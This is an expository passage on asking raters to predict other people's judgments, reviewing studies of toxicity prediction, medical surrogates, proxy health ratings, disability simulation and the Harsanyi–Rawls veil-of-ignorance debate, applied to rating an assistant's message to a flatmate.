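Duan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*, avoided this problem by asking what percentage of a group would call a comment toxic. They used 120 online comments, half aimed at women and half at men. First, 546 people gave their own labels, with about 54 women and 54 men labelling each comment. Another 258 people then estimated these percentages for women, for men, or for both.

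When every label cost the same, asking members of the group for their own opinions gave better estimates than asking anyone to predict them. The predictions varied less from person to person, but they shared a bias that adding raters did not remove. People tended to guess too low for comments most of the group found toxic and too high for the others.

Predictions were more accurate than group members' own labels when members were expensive to reach and the budget was small. Suppose 60% of women find a comment toxic, and the budget covers either one woman's label or ten men's predictions. The woman answers yes or no, so the estimate is 100% or 0%, which is off by 40 or 60 points. If the men's predictions average 40%, they are off by 20. With a larger budget, the women's labels are more accurate than the predictions. Ten women's labels would typically be off by about 15 points and 50 by about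 7, while 50 men's predictions averaging 40% would still be off by 20.

Two changes improved the predictions. The first was to have raters estimate the percentages for women and for men side by side, which produced less biased estimates than asking about one group alone. This is direct evidence for labelling from several viewpoints, as long as raters consider them together. Perhaps the comparison made raters think about how the two groups differ. However, the set of comments was small, and nobody has shown that the method also helps with political groups or the parties to a private dispute.

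For the second improvement, Duan and colleagues combined many cheap predictions with one to three labels from the group itself. Their procedure estimates each predictor's usual error, separately for toxic and harmless comments, and subtracts it. It then moves the result partway towards the group's own labels. For example, if the corrected predictions average 50% and two out of three women call the comment toxic, giving the women's labels a weight of 0.3 yields 0.3 × 67 + 0.7 × 50 = 55%. The procedure then uses this new figure to estimate the predictors' errors again. This mixture gave the best estimates of all the methods they tried when budgets were limited and access to the group was expensive, but asking the group was still usually best when budgets were large.

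*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) added labels and predictions from non-binary people to this dataset. Overall, human predictors underestimated how many members of a group would find a comment toxic. They made larger errors about groups other than their own, most clearly when women made predictions for men. Language models often did better than people at the same task, but the researchers warn against extending that result to political orientation without further tests.

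A predictor can also score well by recognising toxic comments, without knowing anything about how groups differ, so Amin and colleagues also tested how well predictors captured the difference between two groups' reactions to the same comment. For men and non-binary people, human predictors captured this difference better than most of the models. The political data could support a similar test focused on the comments that one party found offensive and the other did not.

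### Time and pay

Weerasooriya and colleagues paid raters $3 for each batch of 30 comments. They expected a batch to take 15 minutes, which would have meant $12 an hour. It took 23 minutes, so median pay was $7.80 an hour, just above the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

Raters spent some of that time on the predictions and some deciding whether each comment should be allowed on social media. No group gave only first-person labels, so the study did not measure how much time the predictions added. The researchers underestimated the task's length by a third, even though they had designed it. A developer should time a trial batch with paid raters before setting the rate, or the raters will go unpaid for the time the extra viewpoints take.

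Pay in the study by Duan and colleagues gives another rough indication. They paid people $1.20 to label 24 comments from their own view and $1.60, a third more, to predict percentages for 24 comments. People who predicted for both women and men also received $1.60, although they gave twice as many answers as those who predicted for one group.

Collecting several labels from one rater saves some effort because the rater reads the comment only once. At ten cents per rater per comment, the 2023 design costs about $4,600 for 20 raters on each of 2,310 comments, before fees and repeated batches. But the same raters also gave their own labels, and they included members of every group. A researcher who can recruit six Republicans for each comment hardly needs other people's predictions of what Republicans think, except to study the predictions themselves.

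### Other ways of asking

Researchers were collecting labels from more than one side before the work on political offence. Buechel and Hahn (2017) had annotators label the emotion in a text from the writer's side and from the reader's. The writer labels were vicarious, because annotators had to infer what the writer felt. Later datasets added the writers' own answers. One is Troiano and colleagues' crowd-enVENT (2023), a collection of descriptions of emotional events. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, lists it as having data on both authors and readers. Outsiders misread many of the emotions in the posts that Li and colleagues studied, so a "writer" label from someone other than the writer should count as a prediction.

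The wording of a question can blur this distinction even when members of the affected group answer it. *ModelCitizens* (2025) recruited 828 raters from inside and outside eight identity groups that often face abuse online, and asked all of them whether a post would be toxic to the group it targeted. A member of that group could answer with a personal reaction or with a guess about how other members would react. Developers who want first-person labels need to ask for them separately.

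Kwon, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling in Their Shoes*, report more encouraging results when raters did an exercise intended to make them consider views other than their own before labelling sexist material. The raters' agreement with a consensus of experts rose by 8 to 20 percentage points, and language models trained on their labels also matched the experts better, by about 16%. These results may not contradict the experiments by Eyal and colleagues, because the standard here was expert opinion, not the reactions of the people the material was about. The exercise may have taught raters to apply the experts' definition of sexism more consistently, which is useful for moderation but doesn't show that they could tell how a particular woman would feel about a particular post.

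### Using labels that are partly wrong

Inaccurate predictions can reveal what groups believe about each other. In *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025), Democrats and Republicans estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much a typical member of the other party supported political violence and undemocratic practices. On average, they overestimated that support on every question. The researchers wanted to reduce hostility by showing people charts of such errors. The errors are the useful data for that purpose, but measuring them requires the other party's actual answers.

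Developers could apply the same comparison to their raters. If raters regularly predict that flatmates will accept short notice and real flatmates object, the developer can correct the predictions. The corrections should be specific to the subject. On general comments, Republicans and Independents predicted each other's opinions about as well as if they had simply given their own, but they did much worse on abortion.

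Separate labels also show whether a rater noticed a conflict. Suppose two raters prefer the blunt message that tells a flatmate to leave by Sunday. One predicts that the flatmate would prefer the month's notice, and the other expects the flatmate to be happy with Sunday. A single preference label would hide this difference. The developer may want to discuss priorities with the first rater and check the second rater's assumption with real flatmates.

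However, predicting that a post will offend someone isn't enough to decide what to do about it. Of the general comments they found offensive, Democrats and Republicans each wanted only 23% removed from social media, and Independents 17%. The flatmate may likewise dislike every message about moving out and still think one of them is fair. Asking raters which response the flatmate would choose avoids having to guess the choice from offence labels.

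Vicarious labels could also help a developer decide where to spend money on first-person ones. The developer should collect first-person labels on the items where predictors disagree, and also ask members of the affected group about a random sample of the items where predictors agree. On the abortion comments, Republicans and Independents agreed most about how Democrats would answer where their predictions failed to match Democrats' actual answers. A developer who trusted the predictions whenever they agreed would have missed these errors.

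## Relatives, doctors and the public answering for patients and disabled people

When a patient is unconscious or too confused to decide, doctors usually turn to a relative. Under American medical ethics, the relative or other surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgment. The surrogate is in effect giving a vicarious label. Surrogates have often known the patient for decades, so their accuracy suggests how well raters could do if they knew far more than they normally do about the person they answer for.

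### How often surrogates are right

Nobody can ask an unconscious patient what they want, so researchers test surrogates on hypothetical cases. Patients who can still decide say, for example, whether they would want a ventilator if they were in a coma after a major stroke, and the surrogate separately predicts their answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) pooled 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment made no significant difference.

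The studies used 151 scenarios, more than 90% of which concerned treatment needed to save or prolong life, according to the same team's *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). The patients were imagining too, since someone who says they would refuse a ventilator is predicting what they would want in a condition they have probably never been in. The 68% figure measures how often surrogates matched that prediction, which may differ from what the patient would want when the time came.

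Later results are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a research review, reports median agreement of 71%, with the middle half of results between 64% and 75%. Agreement is much lower in some groups. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study of African-American dialysis patients in which only 35% of patient-surrogate pairs agreed on the goals of end-of-life care. Surrogates' confidence had little to do with whether they agreed with the patient.

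Percentages like these don't correct for agreement by chance. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* studied 200 pairs and found 76.5% agreement over four choices, but hardly any beyond chance. Some figures in the table are calculated from the study's counts.

| Choice after a stroke | Agreement | Kappa | Surrogate refused, patient would accept | Surrogate accepted, patient would refuse |
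|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug instead of nothing | 96% | 0.18 | 4 pairs | 4 pairs |
| Procedure to remove the clot instead of the drug | 87% | 0.07 | 17 | 9 |
| Standard clinical trial instead of the drug | 74% | 0.11 | 34 | 18 |
| Trial that adapts as results come in | 49% | −0.02 | 59 | 43 |

Nearly every patient wanted the drug, so a surrogate who knew nothing about the patient would have been right 97.5% of the time by saying yes. On the adaptive trial, where patients were divided, surrogates did no better than chance. Of the 188 mismatches, 114 were errors of caution, in which the surrogate refused something the patient would have accepted. But most of these involved experiments or an extra procedure, so they don't show that relatives would be too quick to switch off a ventilator.

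Asking had helped the couples studied by Eyal and colleagues only with the statements they discussed, which may explain why conversations didn't help here. A patient who once said "I don't want to be a burden" has not said whether they would want a ventilator after a stroke. Some smaller studies did find a benefit, including one from 1994 with 50 pairs. In other studies, talking seems mainly to change how sure people feel. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, summarises evidence that surrogates who have discussed the subject are less likely to answer "don't know", but are not clearly more accurate.

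Instructions may help more here than they did in the laboratory. One systematic review found that relatives predicted better when researchers told them to use substituted judgment, possibly because many surrogates otherwise consider what is good for the patient rather than what the patient would want. In a survey of mainly white, educated American women, 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people who want to respect their partner's wishes still cannot entirely set aside their own.

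Doctors are not a reliable substitute either. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated wishes matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time. Some of the mismatches may come from poor record-keeping rather than poor prediction.

Researchers have also proposed algorithms that predict a patient's choice. In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea. The other five said they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, so a prediction was no use to them. Surrogates wanted to keep the final decision, and some worried that hospitals would use the predictions to deny expensive care.

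### Two ways to fill in a patient's questionnaire

Hospitals and health economists also need someone to describe the health of patients who can't do it themselves. The EQ-5D, a widely used questionnaire, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A formula converts the answers into one score, where 1 is full health, 0 is as bad as being dead, and negative scores are worse than being dead. A relative or carer who answers as a proxy gets one of two versions, which asks either for their own view of the patient's health or for the answers the patient would give.

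*How are you doing in the eyes of your spouse?* (Tol, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021) tested both versions with 120 patients at an Amsterdam orthopaedic clinic and the relatives or friends who had come with them. None of the patients had cognitive impairments, so their own answers were a sound standard for judging the proxies' answers. Each proxy completed both versions in random order, separately from the patient. Everyone also rated the patient's overall health from 0 to 100.

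| | Patient | Proxy's own view | Proxy answering as the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average EQ-5D score | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Agreement with the patient | | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Average rating from 0 to 100 | 69.7 | 66.5 | 66.3 |
| Agreement with the patient | | 0.53 | 0.64 |

The agreement figures are intraclass correlations, which reach 1 when every proxy gives the same score as their own patient. Answering as the patient improved agreement on both measures, though the margins of error overlap. On the 0-to-100 rating, agreement improved even though the proxies' average came no closer to the patients' average. This can happen because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. If two patients rate their health at 60 and 80 and their proxies answer 80 and 60, the averages match even though each proxy is off by 20 points.

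In dementia, the average gap between carers' and patients' ratings was smaller when carers answered as the patient would, but *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives* mostly compares different studies using different questionnaires. On the questionnaire with the most data, the gap was about the same under both instructions, at 4.3 and 4.2 points. Carers answering as the patient also tended to rate quality of life too high in mild and moderate dementia and too low in severe dementia, so some of their errors cancelled out in the average. The evidence on severity comes from only six results.

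Two studies in the review used both instructions, which makes for a fairer test. In one, patients rated their quality of life at 34.7 points on average. Carers rated it at 29.5 from their own view and 32.1 when they answered as the patient, which halved the gap. Answering as the patient probably helps, but agreement on individual patients remains low. Across the few studies that measured it, the correlation was 0.36 for proxies answering as the patient and 0.26 for proxies giving their own view.

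Nobody knows how closely proxies follow either instruction, according to *Carers' interpretation of the recall period and perspective-taking*. The wording also varies a good deal. The review *Proxy reporting in health* found that some researchers gave only a brief instruction, while others told carers to put themselves in the patient's shoes and "forget yourself".

Patients' own answers are not always the best standard. In one care-home study described in *Assessing the psychometric performance of EQ-5D-5L in dementia*, 76% of residents said they had no problems with self-care, while staff said this of 14% of residents and relatives of 10%. A nurse can observe whether someone can wash and dress, and in *Enhancing HRQoL assessment for economic evaluation in dementia populations* staff ratings of self-care followed changes in symptoms better than residents' ratings did. But residents are better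 placed to judge how much needing help with washing bothers them.

### Oregon asks the public

Patients and carers may disagree partly because they make different comparisons. People with dementia often compare themselves with others their age, while relatives remember what the person used to be able to do. The public can make neither comparison when it rates the lives of disabled people it has never met. In the early 1990s, Oregon used such ratings to help decide which treatments to pay for.

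Oregon wanted to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to more residents. To pay for this, it planned to rank treatments and stop covering those at the bottom of the list. The ranking drew partly on a telephone survey of 1,001 Oregonians. *Who gets to live?*, a critical article, describes how interviewers would ask them about the quality of life of a person with each condition.

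Surveys of this kind often break conditions down into attributes. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (1992), written for Congress, gives an example with five attributes: physical function, social function, emotional well-being, pain and cognitive ability. Three levels for each make 243 combinations. A respondent told only that someone has "severe limitations" in physical function does not learn how that person works, travels or brings up children.

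On 3 August 1992, Louis Sullivan, the federal health secretary, refused to approve the plan unless Oregon changed it. His department's main reason was that the plan would discriminate against disabled people and violate the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (HHS, 1992). The department found considerable evidence that the ranking was based in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than other people's. It objected specifically to the public survey.

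But the survey was only one part of the ranking. Officials had first sorted treatments into categories. Those that prevented death and led to full recovery came first, maternity care came second, and those that prevented death without full recovery came third. Officials used quality-of-life scores only within these categories, along with data on outcomes and their own sense of what was reasonable. A treatment that saved someone's life but left them disabled would therefore have started lower on the list even if disabled people had supplied the ratings instead of the public.

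Some Oregonians suspected that the real reason for the rejection was politics, since President George H. W. Bush was about to run for re-election. Oregon revised its ranking process the same year. *The "Oregon Plan" and the ADA*, a law review article, examines the revision. The federal government approved the new version in March 1993, so its rejection of the earlier version had not ruled out setting priorities altogether.

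Using disabled people's own ratings would also have made preventing disability look less valuable. Suppose the public rates life with paralysis at 40 out of 100, and people who are paralysed rate it at 85. A year of life for a paralysed person counts as 0.40 of a healthy year under the public's ratings, which makes keeping that person alive look like poor value. It counts as 0.85 if the service uses paralysed people's ratings, but preventing paralysis then gains only 15 points instead of 60. A health service that wants to treat paralysed people equally and also pay for prevention can't do both using one set of ratings. It has to decide separately how much quality of life should count in decisions about keeping someone alive.

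### What a blindfold leaves out

The invented ratings follow a common pattern. The orthopaedic patients rated their health higher than their relatives did, even when the relatives tried to answer as the patients would, and people with dementia usually do the same. Neither group represents disabled people in general, but similar claims are common in writing on disability. *Social Abjection and Our Ability to Imagine* (2023) contrasts happy, meaningful and rich lives with the frequent assumption that disability means suffering.

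Lowered expectations may explain some disabled people's ratings of their own lives, but such ratings aren't wrong in the way that a claim to need no help with dressing can be. People also disagree about what makes a life good. Stramondo's *Why Bioethics Needs a Disability Moral Psychology* discusses the view that some disabled people prize self-determination over self-sufficiency, and interdependence over independence. A rater who values doing everything alone will mark down a life with a paid assistant, while the person living it may value deciding what the assistant does.

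Giving raters some experience of a condition by simulating it may lower their view of what people with that condition can do. In *Stumbling in Their Shoes* (Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven, 2015), blindfolded participants did everyday tasks such as sorting coins and filling a glass as full as possible without spilling. Afterwards, they rated blind people's ability to live independently lower than people who had not worn a blindfold did.

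Silverman, who is blind, explained the result in the National Federation of the Blind's *The Impact of Disability Simulations*. Sighted people draw on their own experience, so they imagine the beginning of blindness, when they close their eyes and try to do something without any of the skills blind people have. Psychologists use the term "impact bias" for the wider tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings.

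Suppose a woman who loses her sight can do 15% of her usual tasks alone on the first day, 45% after three months of training and 80% after two years. Someone who wears a blindfold for an hour can do about as much as she could on the first day. Wearing it for a whole day wouldn't help much, because the wearer would still have no training with a cane or a screen reader and no reason to rearrange the kitchen. The exercise may be a fair guide to what people need on the day they lose their sight, but it is a poor guide to whether a blind accountant can do the job.

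In the two *Crip for a Day* experiments, participants felt more warmth towards disabled people after simulating impairments such as low vision or dyslexia, but their attitudes to interacting with them did not improve. The 50 students in the second experiment also expressed more pity. *The Perils of Playing Blind* argues that many of disabled people's problems come from pity and paternalism, not callousness. If an employer asks an AI assistant how to tell an employee who is going blind about a change of duties, a sympathetic rater may prefer the response that offers easier work, while the employee might prefer the one that offers a screen reader.

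Silverman suggested that a better exercise would teach people how to adapt, according to CU Boulder, where the study took place. A rater playing the flatmate could make the same mistake as the blindfolded participants by imagining the moment the flatmate reads the message but not life in the new flat three months later. Asking about both moments would at least make the rater consider the later one.

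### Whether people can trade positions

Better instructions can correct particular mistakes, but the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (1997) objected to the whole idea of taking another person's point of view. She was answering Seyla Benhabib, who held that moral judgment involves imagining everyone else's standpoint. *Knowing Differently Situated Others* (Ford, 2009) applies Young's argument to teachers and pupils.

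1. Adopting someone's standpoint in imagination requires that the two positions be interchangeable.
2. A position consists partly of relations to other people. Being a daughter includes being younger than a particular mother and having grown up in her care.
3. The mother cannot take over that position in imagination, because she brings her own age, history and side of the relationship with her.
4. People who try anyway usually impose their own view on the other person. This does most damage when they also have power over that person.
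5. They should therefore assume that they cannot see things from the other's perspective, and learn by asking and listening.

A landlord who imagines being a tenant who has a month to move out may still imagine someone with savings and a house. A veil-of-ignorance instruction has the same problem, because a rater who might turn out to be the tenant still has to work out what being the tenant would be like.

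The first step is the weakest. A rater can predict which of two messages a tenant would choose without exchanging positions with the tenant, just as a doctor can know that a broken leg hurts without having one. The fourth step is a claim about what usually happens, and the evidence is mixed. Surrogates do bring in their own wishes, but assuming that others are like oneself sometimes gives the right answer, as it did for the married people in the 1987 study. Young's conclusion is better supported than the argument for it, since asking worked much better than imagining among the couples.

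Other philosophers have tried to keep part of Benhabib's view. *Asymmetrical Reciprocity and Practical Agency* argues that fully recognising another person requires seeing both what the two people share and what separates them. Listening seems to require both too. A landlord who hears "I can't find a deposit by then" has to relate it to a money worry of their own, or the words will mean little, and accept that the tenant's worry may be much worse.

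Mackenzie and Scully take the objection further in *Moral imagination, disability and embodiment* (2007), arguing that people's bodies shape what they can imagine, which makes it hard to judge the quality of life of someone with a very different body. *Social Abjection and Our Ability to Imagine* replies that inability is not always the obstacle. People may be able to imagine disabled lives better but be put off by bodies that society treats as abnormal, so evidence that they imagine these lives badly doesn't show that they can't do better.

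### Experiences nobody can imagine beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that even willing, well-informed people can't accurately imagine some experiences they haven't had. An experience is epistemically transformative if having it is the only way to learn what it is like. Becoming a parent is Paul's best-known example. People normally choose by imagining each outcome and judging how good it would be. With a transformative experience, they can't imagine the outcome accurately, which leaves a gap where its value should go (Paul, 2019, *Reply to Symposiasts*).

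Paul writes about the choices people make about their own lives, but the argument also applies to raters. If a sighted rater cannot know what it is like to have been blind for 20 years, and needs to know that to judge how good such a life is, then no instruction to role-play a blind person can produce a sound rating.

Kind (2018), in *What Imagination Teaches*, disputes the first of those premises. She argues that the case for experiences that are in principle impossible to imagine is weaker than many philosophers think, and that skilled imaginers can work towards an unfamiliar experience from familiar ones. A childless person who has looked after a sick sister's baby for a month has more relevant experience to draw on than one who has only read about parenthood. This helps with experiences that resemble ones the rater has had, but an hour in a blindfold also seems to resemble blindness,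 and it misled people.

The second premise is easier to reject. Someone can know how good an experience is for others without knowing what it is like, because those others can tell them. A rater who reads that eight out of ten long-term wheelchair users are satisfied with their lives has a reason to abandon a guess of 40 out of 100, even if they still can't imagine using a wheelchair. Paul could answer that other people's satisfaction doesn't settle how someone deciding about their own future would feel. But a rater only has to predict what people in that position say, and their testimony is direct evidence of that.

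Testimony can improve imagination as well as replace it. *Social-epistemic practice and the limits of imagination* (2022) holds that people understand others by drawing on their own experiences and the people they know, and that they can expand this understanding by learning from others. A rater who has heard a blind commuter describe an ordinary journey to work will imagine it differently from one who has only worn a blindfold, and may notice that a response recommending a taxi doesn't address what the commuter needs.

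Even then, the rater is relying on the people whose accounts the developer happened to collect. If eight out of ten wheelchair users are satisfied, the average doesn't show whether a particular response will affect someone like them or someone like the other two. The accounts can also fail to cover the question, as the surrogates' conversations with patients often did. A blind commuter's story about trains won't help much with a letter about a guide dog in a rented flat. Somebody would have to ask blind tenants, and some researchers have begun asking disabled people to evaluate language models' responses themselves.

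## Choosing rules for sharing without knowing one's place

The veil instruction comes from political philosophy, where the two thinkers most associated with the idea disagreed about what someone behind the veil would choose. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1953 and 1955 for the arrangement with the highest average welfare. The philosopher John Rawls later argued for the one that does most for whoever ends up worst off.

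### A thick veil and a thin one

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) looked for principles for a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution, markets and the family. People tend to favour principles that suit them. A rich man might call taxes for welfare unjust, and would probably say the opposite if he were poor. Rawls therefore imagined people choosing principles together without knowing their class, wealth, intelligence or strength. They also don't know how developed their society is, which generation they belong to, whether they dislike risk or what they think makes a life good. They do know general facts about economics and psychology.

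Since nobody can tell which principles would benefit them, nobody has a basis for bargaining, and the same arguments convince everyone. Rawls concluded that people in this position would first secure equal basic rights, then accept inequalities of wealth and authority only if these made everyone better off, particularly those with least. This second part contains what he called the difference principle, a strict version of the worst-off principle.

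Harsanyi's model hides much less from the chooser than Rawls's does. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi, 1975), a review of Rawls's book, restates this earlier model. The chooser compares two social systems, assuming an equal chance, 1/n in a society of n people, of taking each person's place. They can consider what every person has and wants, and the only thing they don't know is which person they will be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* calls Rawls's veil thick and Harsanyi's thin.

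The instruction for the flatmate message uses a thin veil. The rater can consider what the user, the flatmate and the landlord each stand to gain or lose, and must treat the three positions as equally likely. A developer who includes the equal-likelihood requirement has adopted Harsanyi's main assumption, perhaps without noticing.

### The largest average and the largest minimum

Call the welfare of person i under response x wᵢ(x). The two rules are then:

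Harsanyi: choose the response with the largest [w₁(x) + … + wₙ(x)] / n

Rawls: choose the response with the largest min[w₁(x), …, wₙ(x)]

In the flatmate case, the user, the flatmate and the landlord scored 10, 2 and 7 under the blunt Response A, and 6, 5 and 6 under Response B, which offers a month's notice. A has the higher average, 6.33 to 5.67, and B has the higher minimum, 5 to 2. With the same number of people, the highest average is also the highest total, so Harsanyi's rule amounts to the maximising principle. Rawls meant his rule for the institutions of a whole society, and a message between flatmates is far from that use.

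The lowest score doesn't reflect how much other people gain. Suppose a third response gave the user and the landlord 10 points each and the flatmate 4.9. Its average would be 8.3, but a rater who looks only at the lowest score would still choose B, because 5 is more than 4.9. Harsanyi described a similar case, in which two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other is dying of cancer and would gain a few months. Under the worst-off principle, the cancer patient gets the drug. Harsanyi thought that both utilitarianism and common sense favored treating the otherwise healthy patient, who would benefit much more.

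The average can be just as insensitive to one person's loss. If the flatmate's score under A fell from 2 to 0.1, A would still have the higher total, 17.1 to 17. Rawls argued that people who see themselves as equals would not agree to a principle that could impose lasting losses on some of them merely because others gained more.

### Probability and risk

Harsanyi's chooser assumes an equal chance of being in each position because they have no reason to think one more likely than another. Harsanyi also gave a reason unrelated to probability, that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. Rawls accepted that equal chances would be the reasonable assumption if people behind the veil used probabilities at all, but he objected to using probabilities without evidence.

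In *John Rawls and the "Veil of Ignorance"*, Davies gives the example of someone who knows that 90% of their society is Catholic. That person could arrange for Catholics to get most of the rewards and would very likely benefit. The flatmate case has a milder version of the same problem. Two of the three parties do better under A, so a rater with an equal chance of being any of the three has a two-in-three chance of gaining from the flatmate's loss.

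Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid using probabilities, because people's choices reveal them. Someone who would rather receive $100 if a candidate wins than if the candidate loses is treating the candidate's chance of winning as at least 50%. By the same reasoning, he argued, people who judge every option by its worst outcome are acting as if that outcome were certain or almost certain.

A single choice of B doesn't require such pessimism, however. If the user's and the landlord's positions are equally likely, B has the higher expected score once the chance of being the flatmate passes about 45%. Under the instruction, that chance is 33%. A developer who sees raters choose B therefore can't conclude that they follow Rawls, because they may just think the flatmate's position is somewhat more likely than they were told.

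They may also dislike risk. Harsanyi's best-known example against judging options by their worst outcome is a New Yorker choosing between a dull job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means catching a plane, which might crash. Anyone who goes by the worst outcome has to stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job is.

Rawls agreed that the rule is a bad guide to most decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, he thought it reasonable when three conditions hold:

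1. The chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities.
2. The cautious option guarantees something acceptable, and the chooser cares relatively little about getting more.
3. The other options could lead to results that the chooser could not accept.

He thought the choice of a society's basic principles met all three, since people have to live with those principles permanently. Even a keen gambler has reason to be cautious, because they might otherwise end up in a repressive society where they can't gamble.

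The flatmate instruction supplies the probabilities, so it fails the first condition, though Rawls later said that this condition mattered least. The other two depend on facts that the scores don't include. The case for caution is fairly weak if leaving by Sunday means a week on a friend's sofa, but much stronger if it means sleeping in a car.

Rawls also objected that Harsanyi measured welfare by people's willingness to gamble, which Rawls thought had no moral significance. Harsanyi answered that the risks people will take show how much they want something. He reasoned that someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 must value the $1,000 at least a thousand times as much as the $5. Scores on such a scale already include people's feelings about risk, so a rater who added extra caution would count those feelings twice.

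A real rater's scores are more likely to be rough impressions, so some extra caution may be reasonable. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them is one way to be more cautious, because it treats halving anyone's welfare as equally serious. Response A then gets 10 × 2 × 7 = 140 and B gets 6 × 5 × 6 = 180. B scores higher, even though this rule doesn't give the flatmate absolute priority.

### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

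Both rules require the rater to compare different people's welfare. In the encyclopedia entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) explains that the average depends on how much each person gains or loses, while the minimum depends on how well off each person is. The table shows what happens to the flatmate scores if the rater misjudges either of these.

| Correction to the scores | Response A | Response B | Higher average | Higher minimum |
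|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 2, 7 | 6, 5, 6 | A | B |
| Everything matters half as much to the user | 5, 2, 7 | 3, 5, 6 | Tie | B |
| The flatmate is 5 points better off either way | 10, 7, 7 | 6, 10, 6 | A | A |

In the second row, the rater had overestimated how much the user cares, perhaps because the request describes the user's frustration at length. Correcting this makes the two averages equal, and any larger correction would give B the higher average. The minimum still favours B. In the third row, the flatmate is much better off than the rater thought. That doesn't change how much the flatmate loses under A, so the average still favours A. But the flatmate is no longer in the worst position, so the minimum now favours A instead of B.

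Rawls avoided some of these difficulties by comparing primary goods, his term for things people need whatever their aims, such as rights, opportunities and income. A rater could compare days of notice and the cost of moving, which are easier to check than happiness. But a month's notice is worth more to a flatmate with two children and no savings than to one whose sister has a spare room.

### Circumstances or tastes

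A rater who imagines being the flatmate can take on the flatmate's circumstances alone, or their tastes and values as well. Harsanyi insisted on both. To judge whether a diet rich in fish is fair to the students in a dormitory, he pointed out, people have to consider whether the students like fish, not whether they like it themselves. His encyclopedia entry expresses this as a formula:

welfare of person i = V(position of i, personal characteristics of i)

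A person's position is their resources and situation, and their characteristics are whatever makes their tastes differ from other people's. V stands for the psychological laws that connect position and characteristics to welfare. Harsanyi assumed these laws are the same for everyone. A rater who takes on only the flatmate's circumstances combines the flatmate's position with the rater's own characteristics.

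Suppose the rater gives A a 2 for the flatmate because the rater would hate such an abrupt ending. The flatmate finds long goodbyes worse and would give A a 6. A's scores then become 10, 6 and 7, which give it both the higher average and the higher minimum. In this case, getting the flatmate's tastes right matters more than choosing between Harsanyi and Rawls.

But a rater who fully adopts someone else's tastes adds little of their own to the judgment. Harsanyi argued that anyone with another person's genes and life history would presumably have that person's preferences. If so, "what would I want if I were the flatmate, tastes included?" has the same answer as "what does the flatmate want?" A thin veil then amounts to three vicarious labels and a rule for combining them. Its results can be no better than the rater's predictions, and spouses, patients' relatives and members of rival political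 groups often got such predictions wrong. Harsanyi expected the most errors about people from very different cultural and social backgrounds.

Some tastes arguably shouldn't count. Suppose 3 of the user's 10 points under A come from the pleasure of humiliating the flatmate. Without them, A's total drops to 16, and B wins with 17. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly argues that a law may be unjust even if it gives equal consideration to everyone's desires, because those desires can include racial prejudices that an unjust society has encouraged. Rawls hid people's desires from them partly so that they could choose principles for judging which desires are acceptable. A rater behind a thin veil sees the user's spite and has to decide whether to count it.

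### Groups choosing how to divide incomes

In *Choosing Justice*, the political scientists Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) attributed the disagreement between Harsanyi and Rawls to their method. Each had reasoned alone, from his own point of view, about what other people would agree to. Frohlich and Oppenheimer thought it better to have people argue the question in a laboratory.

Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, created conditions close to those Rawls had described. They tested his predictions that people would agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income and that they would choose to make the worst-off person as well off as possible. According to Angry Bear's blog post *Rawls Part III* (2003), the participants were undergraduates in groups of five who first heard an explanation of Rawls's principle.

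Most groups preferred a compromise that maximizes the average income, provided that nobody falls below a guaranteed floor. An example with made-up incomes shows how this differs from both philosophers' rules.

| Distribution | Lowest income | Average income | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $40,000 | Highest average |
| 2 | $16,000 | $36,000 | Highest average with a floor of $15,000 |
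| 3 | $19,000 | $25,000 | Highest minimum |

A group with this floor gives up $4,000 of average income to raise the lowest income by $6,000, but refuses to give up another $11,000 to raise it by the last $3,000. This preference resembles Rawls's second condition, since the group cares a great deal about bringing the poorest to an acceptable level and much less about what they get beyond it.

Somebody still has to set the floor. In the flatmate case, a floor of 4 points rules out A, while a floor of 2 allows it, and A then wins on its average. An instruction to "make sure nobody is treated unacceptably" would leave each rater to decide what counts as unacceptable.

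Frohlich and Oppenheimer also wanted to know whether people would still accept a rule after working under it. Critics of redistribution, notably the philosopher Robert Nozick, stress that people have a claim to what they earn. Someone who agreed to share before knowing their place may change their mind once their own earnings are taxed. Raters are never tested this way, because a rater who approves a month's notice doesn't have to live with the flatmate for that month.

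### Insurance or concern for others

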